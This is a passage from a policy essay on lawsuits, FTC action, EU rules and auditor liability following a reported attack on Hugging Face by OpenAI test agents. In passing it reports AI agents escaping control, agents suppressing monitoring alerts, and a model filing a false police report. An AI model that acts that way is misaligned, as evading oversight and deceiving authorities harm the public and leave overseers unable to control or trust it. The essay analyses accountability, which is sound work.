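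OpenAI has a point about its rivals. On 12 November, four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under the same Californian law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for the non-profits, cites an Anthropic model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, Bonta had said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, so he may sue others. But a shared problem is a poor defence against a charge of deception, because if two developers both lose control of agents and only one told its customers that this couldn't happen, only that one misled them.

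The independent report is also of limited help to OpenAI. It is good evidence that the company became more open after the attack, but not that its earlier assurances were true, because the METR and Redwood investigators agreed with OpenAI to leave out the question of whether its safeguards had worked. The later improvements matter more to the remedy, since a judge has less reason to order changes that a company has already made.

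Both accounts of whether OpenAI stonewalled officials could be accurate. OpenAI may have briefed them many times without handing over the records they wanted, and a company chooses what to include in a briefing.

### What a judge could order

The state wants a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be

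80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

That amount is about what OpenAI's free credits to METR were worth. In the earlier inequality, a sanction *S* of that size would be less than the cost of almost any serious safety programme, even if detection were certain.

A court might count violations differently. For the deception claim, it could count each false publication, or each copy that reached the public, because losing control of an agent isn't itself a misleading statement. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If a judge found that OpenAI's assurances had reached a million Californians and set the penalty at only $100 per person, each defendant would owe $100 million.

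Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls unlawful. Those profits could be large or close to zero. One of the two models in the July test had not been released, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so it had no sales. But if the state proved that careless testing brought a later product to market a month early, and that product earned $200 million a month, the sum would be 500 times the $400,000.

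Court-ordered changes could affect safety more directly than either payment. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge might require better monitoring and other safeguards. He also thought that discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. METR's investigators had to rely on what OpenAI gave them, but the state's lawyers can ask a judge to order the company to hand over evidence and can question employees under oath. The public may never see what they find, though, if a judge keeps it confidential or the case settles before trial.

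Florida has asked for something closer to a compulsory audit. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A judge who granted it would impose a duty that Congress has not, and would have to decide who was qualified to do the oversight and what they should check, with no established standard to follow.

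The nuisance claim is the less predictable of California's two claims. Paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to end a Californian nuisance case over lead paint in homes. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment over opioids, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover how a company makes and sells a lawful product. OpenAI could argue that its tests have not harmed most Californians. California argues that anybody who depends on a connected computer is at risk, but a court may hesitate to accept such a broad theory when the known victims are a limited number of organisations.

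California also has a financial interest in the AI industry's growth. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn a multibillion-dollar state deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which suggests that the money did not deter him, but it might still influence how hard the state pushes for an order that would slow OpenAI down.

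Other states have also acted against OpenAI. In June, 42 attorneys general subpoenaed the company over its business practices and effects on users, as Lyn (2026) reports in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*. Eight states sued it in October over harm to ChatGPT users, and 15 have demanded that it preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. These actions had produced more subpoenas than rulings when California filed its case.

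### The Federal Trade Commission's slower route

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has opened an industry-wide investigation after the attack, though Myrow warns that such inquiries can take years. Federal law lets the commission act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

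The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order, often by settlement, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. In one early AI case, DoNotPay paid $193,000 after advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. That sum would be trivial for a frontier developer, but the order that comes with a settlement can last 20 years.

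Facebook's case shows that a second offence can be expensive and that an audit under such an order can fail. In 2012 the company settled charges that it had misled users about privacy, and agreed to have outsiders assess its privacy controls every two years. Facebook hired the assessor, which reported in 2017 that the controls were working effectively, even though newspapers had already revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data harvested from Facebook's users. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating the order, and the new terms let the commission approve or remove the assessor.

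A settlement with the commission could turn an AI developer's voluntary promise into a binding one. The Facebook case suggests that the commission should insist on controlling the choice of auditor in its first order, rather than waiting for a second.

### Europe's optional code

The European Union also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which describes how a developer can evaluate a model, manage serious risks and report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta publicly refused. Unlike the White House accord, the code is a way to comply with duties already in the EU's AI Act. A company that doesn't sign has to meet those duties another way and show the regulator how.

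Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled. It can ask for information, evaluate a model itself and require the company to reduce a risk.

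This power was three and a half months old when California sued, hardly long enough for a contested investigation to end in a fine. Any effect on developers so far must therefore come mainly from their expectation of being fined. It is also unclear how far the Act would cover an experimental model that escaped from a test, because its duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and it exempts some research and testing before that point. California's nuisance claim doesn't depend on whether OpenAI meant to sell the model.

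### Whether companies will promise less

If a broken promise can lead to a lawsuit, a cautious company may stop making promises that anyone could check. Suppose a precise safety promise brings a developer $30 million a year in extra business, and a vague one, such as a statement that it "takes safety seriously", brings $20 million. The developer has a 5 per cent chance each year of breaking the precise promise by accident. If a breach would cost it $100 million in court, the precise promise is worth $25 million a year on average, and the developer makes it. If a breach would cost $300 million, the precise promise is worth only $15 million a year, and the developer's lawyers will recommend the vague one.

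Those lawyers could cite the California complaint. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable partly because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. According to the Associated Press, he also cites the company's October disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a research report it published a month later on how more capable models become harder to supervise. OpenAI also supplied the figure of 80 incidents. A rival might conclude that investigating less and writing less down is safer.

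Yet companies were already reluctant to share information before any state sued over these attacks. Reuters reports that AI firms often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. Dropping the lawsuits would not make companies open about escapes, though fear of being sued could make them more secretive.

The nuisance claim weakens the incentive to stay quiet, because a developer can be liable for the damage whatever it has said. SB 53 weakens it further by requiring large frontier developers in California to publish a safety framework. They can still write an undemanding one, however, and a developer that expects to be penalized for every breach has good reason to do so. A disclosure law therefore needs to require some minimum content, such as how much of its agents' activity a company monitors and who may stop a test.

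A narrower remedy would protect companies that promptly report their own failures. American aviation has worked this way since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and quickly reports it to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty, unless the breach involved a crime or an accident. California could similarly agree not to count a promptly reported loss of control towards penalties, while remaining free to sue over false public statements or a flaw the company left unrepaired. In September, OpenAI adopted a framework under which it will disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain". The state would want other developers to copy that policy, but they are less likely to do so if each disclosure adds $5,000 in penalties.

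Such protection has to exclude deliberate deception. Otherwise Birch could advertise constant monitoring, skip it for a year, and report the resulting accident in time to escape the consequences.

### Who could sue an auditor

An auditor can make a false claim as easily as a developer can. Suppose Birch's auditor never looks at the records but certifies that staff review every alert. Birch could sue for breach of contract, but it has little reason to complain about a favourable report.

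Birch's customers would have a harder time. In 1992 California's Supreme Court ruled in a case brought by investors who had lost money after relying on an accounting firm's audit of a failing computer company. It held that in general only the client can sue an auditor for simple negligence. Outsiders can sue over a careless misstatement if the auditor meant the report for them, and over a deliberate lie if the auditor could reasonably have expected them to rely on it. Courts would probably face the same questions about an AI audit. A customer who received the report directly would have a fairly strong case. A company in Hugging Face's position, which never saw the report, would struggle to show that it had relied on it.

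Confidential reports, like those under the White House accord, therefore protect auditors as well as developers.

Public enforcers face fewer of these obstacles. The Unfair Competition Law applies to an auditor's business just as it does to a developer's, and the FTC has already pursued a certifier. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it rechecked each site every year. The FTC found more than 1,000 cases in which TRUSTe had skipped the yearly check, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle in 2014. Because TRUSTe had misdescribed its own work, the FTC didn't need to show that any of those websites had mishandled personal data.

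That is a sensible limit on auditors' liability in AI. If an auditor that charges $3 million had to cover a $200 million accident whenever it missed a danger, a 1.5 per cent chance of an accident would create an expected loss equal to its whole fee, and small evaluators would leave the market. Even honest auditors will miss things, but that does not excuse an auditor that claims to have run a test it never ran. California's rule that registered auditors must list what they did not assess will make such lies easier to prove, at least for officials who can obtain the report.
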